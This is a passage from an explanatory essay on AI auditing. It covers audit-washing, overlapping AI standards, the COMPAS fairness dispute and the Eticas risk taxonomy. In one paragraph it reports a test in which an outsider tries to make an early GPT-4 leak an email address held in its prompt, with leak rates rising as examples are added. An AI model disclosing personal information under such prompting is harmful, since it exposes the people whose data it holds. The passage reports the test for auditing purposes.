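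Audits can also do harm. Birhane and colleagues warn of "audit-washing", in which a powerful company uses an audit to look accountable while avoiding real scrutiny. If the company chooses the auditor, the question and the data, a favourable report may strengthen its position against the people who complained. More tools for measuring performance would do little to fix this. An auditor would need independence, secure access, and backing from a regulator, court or public campaign able to act on the findings.

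### Overlapping standards

An auditor also has too many standards to choose from when deciding what to measure a system against. Schiff (2026) analysed more than 500 AI standards in *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations*. He argues that lawmakers have left many difficult details to standards bodies, while governments, companies and the bodies themselves compete to write the rules. Organisations may then struggle to choose between standards, or follow one superficially so they can say they comply.

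Having many standards is not a problem in itself. Schiff cites a study that found at least 250 technical standards in the design of a single laptop. Many of those standards apply to separate parts, such as a plug or a wireless connection, whereas AI standards more often define the same disputed ideas, such as fairness and transparency, in different ways.

The dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend, shows how much the definition of fairness can matter. Vadlamani and colleagues describe the news organisation ProPublica's finding that the tool wrongly labelled Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than it did white defendants. The developer replied that a given score meant the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. Each side used a recognised definition of fairness, and both could be right about the figures. An auditor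 told only to check for "fairness" could therefore have passed or failed the tool, depending on which definition they used.

In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) likewise list conflicting principles and the lack of standard metrics among the obstacles to auditing AI. They want clearer guidelines and more consistent international rules.

To reduce the confusion, Schiff proposes better coordination between standards bodies, faster updates and "crosswalks", documents that match one standard's requirements to another's. He also suggests that organisations start with a set of standards that is good enough for their needs and add to it as their capacity grows. This is sensible advice for a small company, although some organisations could use "good enough" as an excuse to choose the easiest standard.

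*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026), from the AI auditing company Eticas, is one of the more detailed attempts at mapping. It divides AI risks into 70 types and matches them to 18 outside frameworks. It links one risk, leaks of personal information, to related passages in seven of these frameworks, including NIST's guidance on generative AI, the AIUC-1 certificate and the EU AI Act.

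They then show how an auditor could turn the risk into a grade, using published results for an early version of GPT-4. In this test, the model receives someone's email address and an outsider tries to make the model reveal it. The model never revealed the address when the prompt contained no examples of this. With one example, it revealed the address in 51% of trials, and with three examples, in 84%. Eticas bases the grade on the worst result, not the average, which would have hidden how easily the safeguard failed. The model therefore gets an E, the lowest grade.

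One test could therefore provide evidence for several frameworks, which would save auditors a lot of repeated work. But frameworks that cover the same topic can have different requirements. For example, the passage in the EU AI Act concerns attacks on confidentiality, so it might not cover an accidental leak. The frameworks may also differ on how many leaks are acceptable.

Eticas publishes the established categories and this example in full, but keeps most of its thresholds for other risks private, so another auditor could use the same categories, run the same test and give the system a different grade. Galdon Clavell and colleagues count at least 74 existing lists of AI risks, in addition to their own.
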